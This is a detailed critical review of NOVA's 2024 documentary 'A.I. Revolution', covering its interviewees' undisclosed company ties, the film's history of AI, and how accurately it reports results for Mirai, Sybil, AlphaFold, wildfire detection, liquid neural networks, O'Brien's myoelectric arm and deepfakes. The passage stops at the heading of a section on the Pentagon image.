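# NOVA's "A.I. Revolution" (2024): how an American public-television documentary presented the benefits and dangers of AI

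## What is "A.I. Revolution", who speaks in it, and how does it explain AI?

NOVA's *A.I. Revolution* is a 53-minute television documentary about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make computers do what otherwise takes human intelligence. PBS, the US public television network, first broadcast it on 27 March 2024 as an episode of its science series NOVA. The journalist Miles O'Brien reported, produced, directed and narrated the film. He interviews scientists and company founders on screen and, as an amputee, tries out an artificial arm that runs on AI software.

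PBS has more than 330 member stations across the country. GBH, a Boston station and PBS's largest supplier of programmes, has made NOVA since 1974. In its press release for the film, GBH (2024) put the series' audience at more than 55 million Americans a year, on television and online. O'Brien therefore addresses a general audience and assumes no knowledge of computing.

### Makers, funders and aims

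The film is the fifth episode of NOVA's 51st season. O'Brien's production company, MOBIAS Media, made it for GBH. Will Toubman was the producer, Caitlin Saks the senior producer, and Julia Cort and Chris Schmidt NOVA's executive producers. A library record for the film also lists Kate Tobin as a producer.

The money came from Carlisle Companies and Viking Cruises; the NOVA Science Trust, with support from two family funds; PBS viewers; and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Congress created in 1967 to pass federal money to public stations. Neither company is in the AI business. Congress cut off the Corporation's funding in 2025, and its board then voted to dissolve it, as MPR News reported in *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026).

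In the press release, the makers describe a film that explains AI before judging it. Cort noted that the media had covered people's fears of AI at length, while many scientists she and her colleagues had talked to were "excited and optimistic". She hoped to give viewers a "deeper understanding of the technology" so that they could make informed decisions. Schmidt promised an account of what AI can and cannot do. In *A New 'NOVA' Documentary Explores the Promises and Perils of A.I.*, by Daniel Hautzinger of the Chicago station WTTW, O'Brien says that AI has "great potential to give us more than it might take away", provided that people discuss its use early and reasonably. The film's tone is mildly optimistic in the same conditional way.

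O'Brien came to the subject as a generalist. According to his official PBS News biography, *Miles O'Brien*, he spent nearly seventeen years at the cable channel CNN, where he covered science, technology, the environment and aerospace. He led sixteen hours of live coverage there when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. He is now the science correspondent of PBS's nightly news programme and makes documentaries for NOVA and for FRONTLINE, GBH's investigative series.

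In February 2014, at the end of a reporting trip to Japan and the Philippines, a case of camera equipment fell on O'Brien's left arm. The injury looked minor, but two days later he had compartment syndrome, in which pressure builds up inside the muscles and damages them and the nerves. His blood pressure dropped during emergency surgery, and the surgeon amputated the arm above the elbow. O'Brien wrote on his blog that the surgeon told him the choice was "between a life and a limb", a line Paul Raeburn quoted when he reported the accident at the time. O'Brien therefore has a personal stake in whether AI can improve artificial arms, and the film makes this clear.

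### The interviewees and their interests

Eleven people carry most of the argument. The second column below gives the role by which O'Brien introduces each of them in the narration.

| Interviewee | Role in the narration | Subject | Tie to a company or product in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of Inflection and, before that, of DeepMind | Chatbots, game-playing AI, proteins, regulation | Chief executive of Inflection; Microsoft announced his hiring on 19 March |
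| Manolis Kellis | Professor of computer science, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Learning in brains and machines, language models | Co-founder of Secure AI Labs, a health-data company |
| Daniela Rus | Director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | History of AI, robots, testing | Co-founder of Liquid AI |
| Alexander Amini | Computer scientist | A self-driving car with a very small neural network | Co-founder of Liquid AI |
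| Regina Barzilay | Computer scientist | Predicting cancer from scans | Co-developer of the prediction models shown |
| Lecia Sequist | Oncologist | Lung cancer | Co-developer of the lung model |
| Petrina Kamya | Theoretical chemist at Insilico Medicine | Drug design | Executive of Insilico |
| Blair Lock | Chief executive of Coapt | Control of artificial arms | Heads the maker of the software in O'Brien's arm |
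| Philip SeLegue | Staff chief at CAL FIRE, California's fire agency | Spotting wildfires | Works for the agency that uses the system |
| Hany Farid | Professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley | Deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video that pass for real) | Was developing GetReal Labs, a deepfake-detection company |
| Yoshua Bengio | AI pioneer | ChatGPT, extinction risk | Scientific director of Mila, a research institute in Quebec |

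The last column lists only known ties, so a person with no company listed may still have outside interests. Barzilay and Sequist, for instance, helped to build the lung-cancer model they describe. Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2023) state in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*, which both women co-wrote, that the model is open source, but this does not show what other arrangements its makers have.

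Seven of the eleven had founded or helped to run an AI company. O'Brien names the companies of three of them, Suleyman, Kamya and Lock. He introduces Kellis, Rus and Farid by their university posts and Amini only as a computer scientist. On-screen captions may have told viewers more, but GBH's press release also lists these four only by their academic work.

The omission hardly matters for Kellis, who talks in the film about brains, Go and grammar, while MIT News' *Enabling AI-driven health advances without sacrificing patient privacy* describes a firm that anonymises medical data for AI researchers. Farid's company was still a secret. GetReal Labs (2024) disclosed at its launch that June that Farid and a venture capital firm had been building it for two years, so he was preparing to sell a remedy for deepfakes while warning PBS viewers about them. He is also a leading academic expert on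 faked images, and his warnings do not depend on the company, but viewers would have wanted to know about his stake in the subject.

The case of Rus and Amini is harder to excuse, because their company had already been announced. Liquid AI (2023) announced its launch on 6 December 2023, sixteen weeks before the broadcast, with Rus and Amini among its four founders and $37.6 million from investors. The company is built around the liquid neural network, a compact design inspired by the nervous system of a tiny worm. In the film, Amini takes O'Brien for a drive in a car steered by such a network and objects that the growing scale of today's AI models is "not sustainable". The company's launch statement made much the same case to customers, promising models that would cost less to run and emit less carbon. Amini may well be right about the engineering, but O'Brien presents the network as university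 research when he could have added a clause saying that its inventors had begun to commercialise it.

Early in the film, O'Brien talks to Pi, the chatbot made by Suleyman's start-up Inflection, and meets Suleyman in London. Suleyman returns in the history of AI, in the segment on proteins and in the closing part on regulation. The film presents him as the founder of a small challenger, but, mostly through bad luck, he was already on his way to one of the largest companies in the industry when it aired. On 19 March 2024, eight days before the broadcast, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella (2024) told his staff in *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot* that Suleyman would run a new division for consumer AI. In the same message, Nadella called OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Microsoft's most important partner. Microsoft also hired most of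 Inflection's employees, Dina Bass (2024) reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*. PBS viewers were therefore listening to an incoming Microsoft executive, which matters most in the closing minutes, when Suleyman argues that a conversation about guardrails should start now.

### The film's history of AI

After the opening, O'Brien uses about a fifth of the film's words to explain where AI came from and how it works. He goes chronologically, with Rus, Kellis and Suleyman as guides.

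The modern story starts with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who designed a machine to break German codes in the Second World War. No recording of Turing's voice survives, so an AI-generated voice reads from a talk he gave on BBC radio in 1951. Turing predicts that by the end of the century people will find it extremely hard to guess whether a man or a machine is answering their questions. "And so, the Turing test was born," O'Brien concludes. Turing had already published the test in 1950, in the paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In the test, an interrogator puts written questions to hidden respondents, one of them a machine, and tries to identify the machine.

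The wrong date is a small slip, but the film also leaves out the interrogator. Kellis later says of ChatGPT's writing that "you can't tell whether this was a human or a machine" and calls this basically the definition of the Turing test. This is a weaker condition than Turing's, because someone who reads a machine's haiku and suspects nothing hasn't questioned the machine.

The documentary then turns to the summer of 1956, when scientists met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and, in O'Brien's telling, named the field. (The organisers had already used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their 1955 proposal for the meeting.) For decades, researchers' ambitions far exceeded what their computers could do, which O'Brien illustrates with a clip from NOVA's first film on AI, from 1978. Researchers at that time were building expert systems. People wrote down specialists' knowledge as a long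 list of rules, such as "if the patient has these two symptoms, order this test", and the program applied the rules to each new case.

O'Brien treats Deep Blue as the high point of this older style. In 1997 the IBM program beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined about 200 million positions a second, working through sequences of possible moves and replies, and chose the line that led to the best position. O'Brien calls the method effective but "brittle", since Deep Blue did not plan as a human player does.

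He then turns to the neural network, the idea on which everything else in the film depends. It is a program of connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted from data. The account in the narration is sound as far as it goes: each unit receives numbers from other units, processes them and passes the result on. The processing is simpler than the word "neuron" suggests. A unit multiplies each incoming number x by a connection strength, or weight, w, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

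output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A single unit can do very little, but millions of them in successive layers can turn the pixels of a photograph into the answer "cat".

Training is the process of adjusting the weights until the network's outputs improve. O'Brien defines it in almost those words, but he does not explain the mechanism until the later segment on mammograms. There he describes a network that guesses what a picture shows and then corrects itself by backpropagation, in which "labeled images are sent back to correct the previous operation". The images are not actually sent back; the program compares the guess with the right answer, expresses the error as a number, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that number.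 It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many examples.

The film's comparison of AI with the brain is more problematic. O'Brien tells viewers that an artificial neural network is "modeled on the human brain" and can learn from experience "like humans do". Kellis first describes how rewards strengthen connections in the brain and punishments weaken them, and later likens machine learning to a child who constantly predicts what will happen next. The comparison is historically fair, because the inventors of neural networks did borrow from what they knew of nerve cells, but it is misleading as an explanation. Backpropagation needs a precise error signal to travel backwards through the whole network, and neuroscientists have not shown that brains learn in that way. A child also learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to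 train a chatbot. During the drive with Amini, viewers hear that the wiring of a worm's nervous system is "completely different than what we see in today's neural networks". This conflicts with the earlier comparison, but O'Brien does not return to it.

The film also skips about half a century of neural network history. O'Brien explains that Turing imagined artificial neural networks, but that computers were not powerful enough for them "until recently". Researchers built simple networks in the 1950s and made backpropagation widely known in the 1980s, and by the 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. GBH's *AI Origins*, a NOVA podcast episode with Rus, discusses why methods "invented 40 years ago" suddenly started working. The film does contain most of the answer, which is faster computers and the huge collections of images and text that became available after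 2000, but it leaves out that the basic method was old by then.

### From Atari to ChatGPT

The first networks the film shows in action play Atari video games of the 1970s and 1980s, including "Space Invaders" and "Breakout". The networks belong to DeepMind, which Suleyman co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Suleyman explains that the program receives every pixel of every frame and learns to associate patterns of pixels with moving left, moving right or firing. Points are the reward, and when a series of actions earns them, training strengthens the connections that led to those actions. Suleyman compares this method, called reinforcement learning, to training a dog.

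AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, came next. Go offers so many choices at each turn that a program could not win by exhaustive calculation, as Deep Blue had. O'Brien clearly explains how AlphaGo trained in two stages, first learning from a large collection of expert games (supervised learning), then improving by playing many millions of games against itself (reinforcement learning). In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a five-game match in Seoul. One of its moves was so strange that experts at first thought it was a mistake.

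O'Brien overstates the difference between AlphaGo and Deep Blue. AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible moves while it played. It used its neural networks to choose which moves to explore and to estimate how promising the resulting positions were, which made the search manageable.

O'Brien goes directly from AlphaGo's surprising move to generative AI, AI that produces new text, images, sound or video. He says AlphaGo's creativity was a hint of what was to come. The transition works well enough on television, but ChatGPT's technical origins are in work on language, particularly the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translating text. The transformer is the "T" in "GPT", but the film never mentions it. O'Brien's history from 2010 to 2016 is in effect a history of DeepMind, probably because he had one of its founders to tell it.

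The passage on ChatGPT also contains the film's most confusing date. O'Brien describes a tool that lets people hold a dialogue with a machine, then says it was "first released in 2018" and that a later version became a sensation in late 2022. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, but that was a research model the public could not chat with. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Read charitably, "it" means the whole family of GPT models, but most viewers will have thought that ChatGPT had existed for four years before it became popular.

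His explanation of what ChatGPT does is better. ChatGPT is a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the sky is", such a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps a high one to "blue" and a very low one to "Tuesday". It picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is how it can write whole essays. During training, the text itself supplies the correct next word, so nobody has to label anything. Kellis calls this self-supervised learning. He goes further than O'Brien, arguing that a program that predicts the next word well is "understanding something about the sentence", such as its style and feeling.

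O'Brien leaves out a second stage of ChatGPT's training, in which OpenAI used example conversations and people's ratings of the program's answers. This stage did much to turn a program that continues text into one that responds helpfully to questions. Bengio comes closest to describing this stage when he recalls his surprise at how much these systems could do "simply by learning to imitate how humans respond". He had expected such abilities to take many more years, or decades.

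### How the film divides its words

The rest of the film covers uses of AI, then its dangers, and ends with O'Brien's arm. The transcript has 7,404 spoken words, excluding speakers' names and sound cues.

| Segment | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teaser and opening | 628 | 8.5% |
| History and how AI works | 1,512 | 20.4% |
| O'Brien's arm (three parts) | 1,197 | 16.2% |
| Cancer prediction | 715 | 9.7% |
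| Proteins and drugs | 547 | 7.4% |
| Wildfires and other uses | 292 | 3.9% |
| Robots and liquid networks | 638 | 8.6% |
| Deepfakes | 1,420 | 19.2% |
| Extinction risk, other dangers and regulation | 455 | 6.1% |

The five segments on uses, including the one about the arm, make up about 46% of the words, and the two on dangers make up about 25%. Extinction risk accounts for 203 words, or just under 3%.

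Word counts only approximate screen time. The narration is dense, while the scenes of O'Brien struggling with the new arm are full of pauses and dropped objects, so the arm probably takes up more than 16% of the 53 minutes, its share of the words. Dividing the film into segments is also partly a matter of judgement, since a "Terminator" joke in the deepfake chapter, for example, also touches on extinction.

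## What benefits does the film show, and are its claims accurate?

O'Brien presents six uses of AI at some length: his own artificial arm, two programs that predict cancer, software for proteins and drugs, wildfire cameras and a self-driving car. All are real, and most work roughly as he describes. His errors are mainly in the numbers. In the worst one, about cancer, he mistakes a measure of ranking for a percentage of correct forecasts.

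### O'Brien's arm

O'Brien normally wears a body-powered arm, which he moves by shrugging his shoulders to pull a cable. In a 2015 report for PBS, he compared the cable to a bicycle brake cable. For the film he tries a myoelectric arm, which is motorised and responds to electrical signals from the wearer's remaining muscles.

Early myoelectric arms responded mainly to the strength of the muscle signal. In The O&P EDGE's *Prosthesis Helps Equestrian Do What She Loves*, Blair Lock, who runs the Chicago company Coapt, compares this to hearing only the volume of a piece of music. Coapt's software also uses the pattern of the signals, which he likens to hearing the tone and melody as well.

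At Coapt's offices, O'Brien puts on a cuff with electrodes that pick up eight signals from his stump. He tells the software which movement he wants, such as closing the hand, and then imagines making it with the hand he no longer has. The muscles produce a faint pattern, which the software stores under that label. When he later uses the arm, a Bayesian classifier compares each new pattern with the stored ones and calculates, for every movement:

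P(movement | signals) = P(signals | movement) × P(movement) ÷ P(signals)

Suppose a pattern appears in 30% of readings when O'Brien imagines closing his hand, in 5% when he imagines opening it and in 5% when he imagines turning his wrist. If the three movements are equally common, the probability of "close" when that pattern appears is 30 ÷ (30 + 5 + 5), or 75%, so the hand closes.

The arm worked badly at home. The Coapt app gave O'Brien's training data four stars out of five, but when he fitted the arm with a hook and tried to set up his basement studio, the hook kept opening on its own and he dropped things. He reset and retrained the system, and the app reported that the electrodes were not making good contact with his skin.

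O'Brien concludes that the "choke point isn't artificial intelligence" but getting his intentions across to it. This is plausible, since no classifier can recover information that the electrodes fail to pick up. He also lost his arm above the elbow, so he no longer has the forearm muscles that move the fingers. Scientific American's *Above-Elbow Bionic Arm Can Control Every Finger* describes how surgeons worked around this problem for one patient by rebuilding the stump and attaching the artificial arm directly to the skeleton. Which part of the system is at fault makes little difference, though, to someone trying to hold a tripod plate.

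O'Brien later told Hautzinger that for usefulness, "rubber bands and a bicycle cable are about equal", a poor return on an arm that he said cost about six figures. He admits that he hadn't practised enough, and other amputees had told him that learning can take many months. We can't judge how well Coapt's software works from one man's experience, especially for people who still have their elbow. But O'Brien deserves credit for leaving the failure in the film.

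Researchers are still working on the problem. Michigan Public's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* (2025) covers an AI-assisted hand from the Utah NeuroRobotics Lab. The lab's study had four participants, one of whom wore the new hand on one arm and an ordinary body-powered hook on the other.

### Mirai and the meaning of "75% to 84% accurate"

Regina Barzilay, who was a breast cancer patient in 2014, developed Mirai with the radiologist Constance Lehman and others. Mirai uses the four standard views of a screening mammogram to calculate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. It is a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images. It slides small grids of weights across the picture, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine the responses into larger shapes. O'Brien describes this well as "many virtual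 magnifying glasses."

O'Brien says the team validated Mirai on more than 128,000 mammograms from seven sites in four countries, and that it is "between 75% and 84% accurate in predicting future cancer diagnoses". The figures come from *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (2022), in the Journal of Clinical Oncology. The study covered 128,793 mammograms and 3,815 cancer diagnoses within five years, from seven hospitals in five countries rather than four: the United States, Israel, Sweden, Taiwan and Brazil.

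The miscounted country is trivial, but the word "accurate" is a serious mistake. The researchers reported concordance indices of 0.75 to 0.84. A concordance index is the share of patient pairs in which a model gives the higher risk score to the one who develops the disease first:

C = P(A's score is higher than B's | A develops cancer before B)

An index of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. At Massachusetts General Hospital, where the index was 0.75, Mirai ranked about three in four pairs correctly. The index doesn't measure how likely a woman with a high score is to get cancer, or how many cancers the model will miss.

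Ordinary accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, would be a bad measure here because only about 30 in every 1,000 mammograms in the study preceded a cancer diagnosis. A program that predicted no cancer for anyone would be 97% accurate but would miss every cancer.

Most viewers will probably have understood "80% accurate" to mean that a woman with a worrying result has an 80% chance of cancer. Imagine a test that catches 80% of future cancers and correctly clears 80% of the women who stay healthy. (This test is only an illustration and is not Mirai.) Among 1,000 women, 30 of whom will develop cancer, it gives these results:

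| | Will develop cancer | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 194 | 218 |
| Cleared | 6 | 776 | 782 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 218 flagged women, or 11%, will develop cancer. There are so many more healthy women than women who will develop cancer that even a modest error rate among the healthy accounts for most of the flags.

Mirai's results depend on where a hospital sets the threshold for "high risk". According to The ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model*, at Emory, one of the American sites, the model flagged 33.9% of future cancers among Black patients and 40.0% among White patients, so it missed at least 60% of the cancers. It correctly cleared more than 90% of the other women in both groups. The developers' original paper, *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2021), reported a similar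 result, with Mirai identifying 41.5% of future cancer patients as high-risk.

GBH's publicity was less accurate than the film. The text run by the San Diego station KPBS, *NOVA A.I. Revolution* (2024), credits Barzilay's network with "over 85% accuracy", which is higher than the concordance index at any of the seven hospitals.

Later tests of Mirai have mostly found weaker results. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a 2024 study of 3,110 women in Mexico, reports a concordance index of 0.63. In *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai and three rival programs on 112,621 British mammograms that had shown no cancer. The four programs had an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.65 and 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer within the period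 scores higher than one who doesn't. They anonymized the programs' results, so Mirai's could be anywhere in that range. Excluding cancers already found at screening makes the task harder, but it also makes the study a closer test of the film's promise that AI can see what the human eye cannot.

Mirai is still useful, because the existing ways of choosing women for extra scans are worse. AJMC's *Rethinking Supplemental Screening* (2026) reports a study of 123,091 mammograms in which Lehman and three colleagues compared the model with breast density, which many American states use to decide who gets insurance cover for additional imaging. Mirai's AUC was 0.71, while density's was 0.53, barely better than chance. Mirai rated 22.7% of the mammograms high-risk and caught 49.1% of the cancers. Selecting women with dense breasts would have flagged 41.4% of the mammograms and caught 46.0% of the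 cancers. Of the mammograms Mirai rated high-risk, 6.2% were followed by a cancer diagnosis within five years, far from what a viewer would understand by "75% accurate".

Doctors have also begun to use Mirai on current patients. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried it at a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured women. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women, and on certain days the staff offered flagged women an immediate reading and, if necessary, further tests that same day. Among women whose screening found cancer, the median wait for a completed biopsy was 5.6 days in the fast group and 73.6 days in the comparison group. These groups had only six and ten cancers, and the study shows that women received care faster but does not show that they lived longer. It also used Mirai's one-year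 score, mainly to find women who probably had cancer already, whereas O'Brien is more interested in forecasts years ahead.

UCSF's *Mirai-MRI* describes a trial, also led by Chung, that offers magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to women whom Mirai rates as high-risk. Hall (2026) reported in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* on a trial of another AI tool. Among women with clear mammograms but high AI scores, those who had an MRI had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". American cancer guidelines for 2026 recommend that women aged 35 and over consider MRI if an AI image score puts their five-year risk above 1.7%. Commercial rivals are also entering the market. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammography News* that the US regulator cleared one, Mammo Risk, in November 2026. The idea O'Brien presented in 2024 has therefore held up better than the figures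 he gave for it.

### Sybil

Sybil estimates cancer risk from lung scans, as Mirai does from mammograms. It uses a single low-dose CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image of the chest, to estimate the patient's cumulative risk of lung cancer by the end of each of the next six years. Simon and colleagues explain that it needs no medical history or markings by a radiologist.

In the film, the radiologist Florian Fintelmann shows O'Brien two scans of the same patient. He can see nothing wrong on the earlier one, but Sybil had marked the place where a problem later appeared. The demonstration is striking, but one successful case chosen for television doesn't show how often the model is wrong. O'Brien then says that Sybil "correctly forecast cancer between 80% and 95% of the time".

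That range doesn't match any set of results in *Sybil* (2023), the developers' paper. They tested the model on three groups of scans and found one-year AUCs of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.94, and six-year concordance indices of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.81. O'Brien's figure looks like a loose rounding of the one-year results. If so, he has again presented a ranking measure as a rate of correct forecasts, and has also used the one-year results, the easier of the two periods to predict, in a segment about predicting cancer "very early on".

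Sybil seems to do less well on patients unlike those in its original tests. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) reports a one-year AUC of 0.666 for hospital patients who already had lasting spots on their lungs. Many of their scans used a contrast dye, unlike the scans used to train Sybil, but excluding the scans with dye raised the AUC only to 0.678. The more likely explanation is that telling dangerous spots from harmless ones is harder than telling people with spots from people without them.

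O'Brien asks Fintelmann what Sybil detects in the earlier scan. Fintelmann calls this the million-dollar question, then wonders whether the answer matters. It matters when a hospital wants to use the model on new patients or new machines, because nobody can say in advance whether the pattern behind the scores will appear in the new scans.

The narrator does say that Sybil is "still in the trial phase". A month after the broadcast, Mass General's *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict Cancer?* (2024) said that trials were under way at the hospital and at other American sites, and repeated the film's percentages. According to the North Carolina Medical Society's *AI Model Predicts Future Lung Cancer Risk*, Sybil might be used in Asia, where more non-smokers are getting lung cancer and many of them don't qualify for screening.

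### AlphaFold and Insilico's drugs

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species to find positions that tend to change together, because these often touch in the folded protein. Its neural network uses patterns like these to predict the protein's three-dimensional coordinates and estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

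O'Brien's account is broadly right. AlphaFold predicted about 200 million protein structures, although DeepMind released most of them in 2022, not in 2021 as viewers might assume. He doesn't mention that the predictions vary in quality. The European Bioinformatics Institute, which hosts them, rated about 35% as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many purposes. Suleyman's description of how information will "unfold over some time series" is slightly confusing, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, not the steps by which it forms. The work's scientific importance is not in doubt, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

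The film then moves to Insilico Medicine, where Petrina Kamya designs molecules that lock onto a disease-causing protein and stop it from working. She sets criteria, the software generates molecules to fit them, and after 48 to 72 hours of computing it ranks the best candidates. Kamya and O'Brien compare this to filtering homes on Airbnb, a slightly odd analogy because Insilico's software proposes new molecules, while Airbnb lists existing homes.

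Kamya expects faster design to make drugs cheaper and to make it possible to develop them for neglected diseases. O'Brien rightly adds that there are "no shortcuts for human trials". Those trials are the larger obstacle, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter them never reach the market. Faster laboratory work saves some money, but large savings would require AI-designed drugs to fail less often.

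O'Brien doesn't mention that Insilico already had a drug in mid-stage trials when the film aired. The company used AI to choose the target protein and design the drug, now called rentosertib, to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients in China, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is promising, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

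### Wildfire cameras

California has more than 1,000 cameras on mountaintops, far more than people can watch. The University of California, San Diego, runs the camera network, which is called ALERTCalifornia. The university and CAL FIRE, the state's fire agency, use a neural network to look for smoke in the video. When it marks something unusual, a dispatcher checks the picture and decides whether to send a crew. In the film, Philip SeLegue demonstrates the system on what looks like "just a little hint of some type of smoke".

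The segment opens by reporting that fires burned nearly 700 acres in one command centre's territory in 2023, compared with 400,000 in 2020. O'Brien says only that the dispatchers "caught a break", but viewers of a story about AI may wrongly credit it with the drop. An extraordinary lightning storm started fires across northern California in August 2020, while the 2023 fire season followed a very wet winter. CAL FIRE began testing the AI only in summer 2023.

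TIME reported a better figure in October 2023, saying that the system had correctly identified 77 fires before anyone called 911 in its first two months. This supports the claim of earlier detection, but it leaves out false alarms and missed fires, and it can't show how many of the 77 would have grown large. O'Brien is careful to say only that "for all they know" the firefighters have stopped some megafires. To find out, researchers would have to compare how far similar fires spread with and without an early alert.

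### The car with 19 neurons

While riding with Amini in the car steered by a liquid neural network, O'Brien asks whether it is running on 19 neurons, and Amini says "Correct." O'Brien later calls it "a worm at the wheel", after *C. elegans*, the worm that inspired the design, which has about 300 nerve cells.

The 19 neurons are only the last part of the driving system. Amini, Rus and their colleagues described a driver of this kind in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2020. In their system, an ordinary convolutional network first reduced each camera image to 32 numbers describing features of the road, and the 19 neurons then turned these into a steering command through 253 connections. The whole system had about 75,000 adjustable parameters. That is still very small for a network that steers a car from video, and building it was a real achievement. However, the task in the paper was limited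 to keeping the car in its lane, which is much easier than driving in traffic.

The neurons are unusual because each one changes continuously over time. In simplified form, the state x of a liquid neuron follows the equation

dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I) × (A − x)

Here, I is the input, τ sets how quickly the neuron's state x fades, A is a value the input pushes x towards, and f is a function the network learns. When f is large, x moves quickly towards A, and when f is small, x drifts slowly back to zero. The neuron's speed of response therefore depends on what is happening on the road, which is why its inventors call it "liquid". A single such neuron can do more than the simple weighted sum in an ordinary network.

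O'Brien exaggerates the contrast with other self-driving cars, which he says "require huge amounts of compute power in the cloud". Companies such as Waymo and Tesla use data centres to train their networks, but the cars make their driving decisions on on-board computers because, as Amini says, a car can't depend on an internet connection. In a later interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, Rus argues for smaller networks in phones as well as cars. But the language models that her company Liquid AI now offers for phones have hundreds of millions of parameters, which makes them far bigger than the film's example.

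### Prediction, not conversation

Most of these systems have little in common with Pi, the chatbot O'Brien opens the film with. Coapt's software, Mirai, Sybil, AlphaFold, the smoke detector and the car each take one kind of data and produce one kind of answer. Insilico's design software is the exception because it generates new molecules. Almost all of the film's evidence for the benefits of AI therefore comes from narrow prediction systems, which researchers can test against later diagnoses, measured protein structures or confirmed fires. The film offers much less evidence about the benefits of chatbots, although they were the reason most viewers had heard of AI by 2024.

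## Which dangers does the film present, and how does it weigh them?

O'Brien spends about three times as many words on deepfakes as on all the other dangers and regulation combined. A short passage near the end covers extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. He names a few other dangers in a sentence or two.

### Farid's demonstration

The deepfake chapter opens with a 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele used AI and a very good impression to put his own words into Barack Obama's mouth. Faked pictures are much older, and O'Brien recalls that Mussolini, Hitler and Stalin all ordered them. Hany Farid replies that only a handful of people used to have the skill, but now "you need almost no skill". He calls this "the classic automation story", in which a tool becomes cheap and easy and more people use it, including "lots of bad people".

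Farid then demonstrates this on O'Brien. About a week before they met in Berkeley, Farid recorded a Zoom call with him. He uploaded 90 seconds of the audio to a voice-cloning service and ticked a box stating that O'Brien had given permission, though he doubts O'Brien had. About 20 seconds later, he could type any sentence and hear it in O'Brien's voice. His team also made a video of a synthetic O'Brien talking about Terminators, and put O'Brien's face on Arnold Schwarzenegger's body. O'Brien thinks the eyes and mouth need work, but says "it sure does sound like me".

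The ticked box, which O'Brien does not question, is the most worrying detail because it is the only safeguard Farid mentions and it relies on the honesty of the person making the fake.

Farid also argues that deepfakes weaken trust in real evidence. People already distrust governments, the media and academics, and now they have a reason to distrust video too. He compares this to "throwing jet fuel onto a dumpster fire". If he is right, deepfakes do harm even when they fool nobody, since a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake. O'Brien advises viewers to "trust, but always verify", though he doesn't explain how an ordinary viewer could do so.

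### Two ways to make a fake image

O'Brien and Farid describe two methods. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two neural networks train against each other. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator, D, receives either a real picture x or one of the generator's, and estimates the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it:

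average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

If the discriminator gives a fake cat a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the generator improves until its cats get 50%, the term falls to log 0.5, or about −0.69.

O'Brien compares the two networks to a student and a teacher. The comparison fairly describes their back and forth, except that the teacher also starts untrained and learns alongside the student. The generator also gets more information from each round than the "nope" in Farid's account, because backpropagation through the discriminator shows which way to change each pixel.

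The newer method is diffusion. A program takes captioned images and adds random noise until nothing recognisable remains. After t steps, the image is

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

where x₀ is the original, ε is the noise and aₜ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0. A neural network sees the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and learns to estimate ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time, guided by the user's text.

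O'Brien says the system first learns "how to turn an image into nothing" and then reverses the process. But adding noise requires no learning, and the network learns only how to remove it. Otherwise the explanation is good. Farid admits he would have expected the method to fail. Neither he nor O'Brien explains how voice cloning works, although the voice is the most convincing fake in the chapter.

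### The Pentagon image

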